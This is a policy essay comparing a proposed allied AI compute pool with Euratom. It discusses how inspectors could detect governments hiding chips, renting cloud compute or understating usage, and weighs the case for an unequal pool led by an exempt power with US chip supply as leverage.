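If the government moved the chips to a hidden building, the pool's inspectors should notice quickly, because chips can be counted. If 5 per cent were gone, inspectors who checked 59 randomly chosen chip positions would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing (1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95), provided they could tell a dummy from a real chip. Plutonium was harder to account for, because measurement error could hide a small loss.

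Finding the hidden building might take longer. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power use of 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts, and Parshall's assumptions give about 8. Both figures are too low for satellites to detect the building reliably. If the government wanted to hide the load behind a factory's meter, Parshall's rule is that the factory should use at least five times as much power as the hidden building, so it would need a factory that already used about 40 megawatts.

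A cleverer government would leave the chips where they were. The 5,000 chips at 40 per cent use do as much work as the whole pool at 2 per cent, so the operator could hide the run by reporting that the pool had averaged 38 per cent when it had really averaged 40. Inspectors would face the old problem of material unaccounted for in a worse form, because efficiency varies from job to job for innocent reasons. Scher and Thiergart also consider a larger deception, in which a run declared at 10^25 operations really uses 1.5 × 10^25.

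Inspectors would have more time to stop a government that seized pooled chips than one that stole plutonium. A government that stole plutonium metal would have all of it from the first day and could shape it into bomb parts in about a week. A government that seized chips would still have to train a model. If inspectors stopped a 90-day training run after 30 days, the government would have only a third of the training done. After the full 90 days, they could still take back the chips, but a copy of the model could already be stored elsewhere.

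### Where the likeness fails

The government in the example might not need to steal anything, because it could rent the chips, whereas nobody rented out plutonium in 1957. Running 5,000 chips for 90 days takes 10.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $22 million at $2 an hour, a price Baker and colleagues use for an H100.

A pool that controls only its own hardware has a serious weakness, because its members can rent compute elsewhere. Adenauer's 1954 promise covered only weapons made on German territory, and a rule limited to chips in members' data centres would leave the same gap. Cloud companies can check who their customers are, but Ansari notes that a customer can split work among several providers or move to another country. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the one by Scher and colleagues restricts outsiders' access to cloud computing. To constrain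 its members, a pool would have to make them declare all the large-scale compute they used, wherever it was and whoever owned it.

Weights that anyone can download cause a different problem, because a member that starts from a published model skips most of the computation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds no obvious nuclear parallel to this. For this reason, Scher and colleagues set a much lower limit for further training of existing models, which the 5,000 chips would exceed overnight. A pool could keep its own weights secret but could do nothing about models that companies elsewhere had already released.

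The amount of computation needed to train a model of a given ability also keeps falling. By contrast, the IAEA has used 8 kilograms as its measure of a dangerous amount of plutonium for decades, because the physics of a bomb does not change. If the operations needed for the same result fall by two-thirds each year, a task that takes 5,000 chips today will take about 560 in two years. A site that size would draw less than a megawatt, well below what Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can distinguish. The pool would have to keep lowering its limits, and would eventually have to inspect an unreasonable number of ordinary businesses. Parshall assumes that a strict treaty would itself slow the efficiency gains to about 1.5-fold a year, which would delay that point.

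Unlike plutonium, which lasts for millennia, AI chips lose their commercial value within a few years. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a quarter's sales would contain almost 16 times as much compute after three years, so a pool that owned 100,000 chips and bought no more would soon own a very small share of total AI compute. Control over new purchases is therefore more valuable than ownership of existing chips. A cheat's hidden chips would also lose importance at the same rate, which is partly why Parshall aims to find covert sites within two years.

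The largest difference is that no country has made a promise about AI comparable to West Germany's earlier promise not to make nuclear weapons. Because of that promise, Euratom's equal rules restrained West Germany more than France. If a compute pool copied the Euratom treaty word for word, any member could declare a project military and claim the exemption, and the inspectors would have nothing to report. A pool meant to restrain its members would first need a separate promise from them, such as not to train models above a stated size outside shared sites.

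Such a promise would also be harder to define. The drafters of 1954 could describe an atomic weapon and the parts made specially for one, but a single AI model may write software, design proteins and help someone break into a power station. Computing operations are easier to measure, but a limit on them would become out of date as training costs fell.

### An exempt leader, ambitious members and an outside supplier

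France was the leading nuclear power in Euratom and secured an exemption for its weapons. The leader of an allied compute pool would be the United States if it joined, and otherwise probably France or Britain. None of them is likely to let partners inspect its military computers. Euratom's history suggests that partners would accept such an exemption, as West Germany did, and that the leader would then stretch it, as France did at Marcoule and Pierrelatte despite the treaty's wording. Partners who wanted to hold the leader to the exemption's limits would need to be able to withhold something it wanted, such as access to shared sites.

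The ordinary members joined Euratom largely for what they could get from it. France wanted help with an enrichment plant, and Adenauer recommended Euratom to his cabinet as a step towards the nuclear option. Governments joining a compute pool would also want capability first, and some would use what their engineers learned there in their own projects. These motives aren't sinister, but a pool that relies on them is fragile. Euratom's supply system, for example, lost most of its purpose when uranium became cheap.

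AI has a close equivalent to the uranium glut. Winter-Levy uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best AI systems and cheap or free alternatives. If the gap is small, a member can download a good model for free and will resent paying for a joint one. If it is large and progress is fast, Winter-Levy expects the United States to restrict access to the best systems, which would make a pool more attractive but also harder to supply. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that open models lag the best systems by three months in some abilities and more than six months overall, and they expect the lag to grow. Their case for a pool depends heavily on that forecast.

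The United States, as outside supplier, did more to hold Euratom together than its members liked to admit. It had enriched uranium to sell, attached conditions to it, and offered more to an integrated community than to separate countries. The supplier to a pool of middle powers would again be American, because sufficient compute means, in practice, US-produced chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. The United States could offer the pool more chips, on better terms, if its members accepted common inspection. That offer would probably do more to secure compliance than any penalty the pool could impose by itself.

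A supplier with that much influence can also undermine the project. Cheap American uranium discouraged a European enrichment plant, and cheap access to American models could discourage a joint European model. The United States gave up its own inspections in 1958 because it wanted a deal, and afterwards it could not judge whether Euratom's inspections were effective. The order of June 2026 suggests that American terms can change within two weeks.

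Today's middle powers have one advantage over the six. In 1957 the Europeans had little nuclear technology that the Americans needed, whereas AI chips now depend on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and memory made largely in South Korea. Winter-Levy recommends building on such points of leverage because they help in almost every possible future. Allies who used them to negotiate together might secure a promise of supply, which Euratom never had.

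### For and against an unequal pool

A pool that binds all members equally may not be achievable. France would not have joined Euratom without freedom to build a bomb, and a country leading in AI would very likely insist on the same freedom for its armed forces. The realistic alternative to an unequal pool may then be no pool and no inspection, which is worse than even the partial inspection Euratom provided.

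An unequal pool can also improve. Euratom gave the IAEA a working inspectorate to build on in 1973, and later agreements closed gaps that the founders had left. A compute pool would produce a chip register, trained inspectors and a habit of reporting, all of which a wider treaty could use. Astralis Foundation's call for research proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, suggests that middle powers could act as neutral parties in verifying agreements, and a pool would give them practice. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting advanced chips would be lower than that of the IAEA's nuclear verification, or at most ten times as high.

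The junior members would also benefit from inspection. Inspection gave West German industry a good answer to foreign suspicion, and a country with a large AI programme and worried neighbours might accept some loss of privacy for the same protection.

The case against pooling compute this way is that a junior member might get less in return than West Germany did, and would give up more. West Germany had American military protection and a place in the Common Market, and it had already promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. A junior member of a compute pool might have none of these reasons to accept unequal terms. France's exemption covered bombs, which West German companies did not sell, but an exempt AI programme could produce models that helped the leader's companies as well as its army. The unequal terms would therefore affect commercial competition too.

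Inspection can also make a dangerous capability respectable, as it did for West Germany's nuclear industry. A compute pool would train engineers and build data centres in countries that might otherwise lack them. People who want more countries to have advanced AI would see this as the pool's purpose, but people who fear that spread should see it as a drawback.

A compute pool would need inspectors sooner than Euratom did. Euratom set up its inspectorate more than three years after the six governments signed the treaty, which was tolerable because West Germany had almost nothing to inspect in 1960. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter would grow almost sixteenfold in three years, and members would be training models during that time without inspection.

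This evidence suggests that an unequal pool is worth having because it lets allies see what the others are doing. It would be a poor way to stop a determined member. To do that, the founders would also need separate promises, control over rented compute and a supplier willing to enforce its terms. The size of the leader's exemption matters more than whether there is one. If the leader withdrew 5,000 chips out of 100,000 and told its partners, they could probably accept it. If it kept three quarters of the compute outside the pool, roughly the American share of the world total, inspectors would have no access to the data centres that mattered most.
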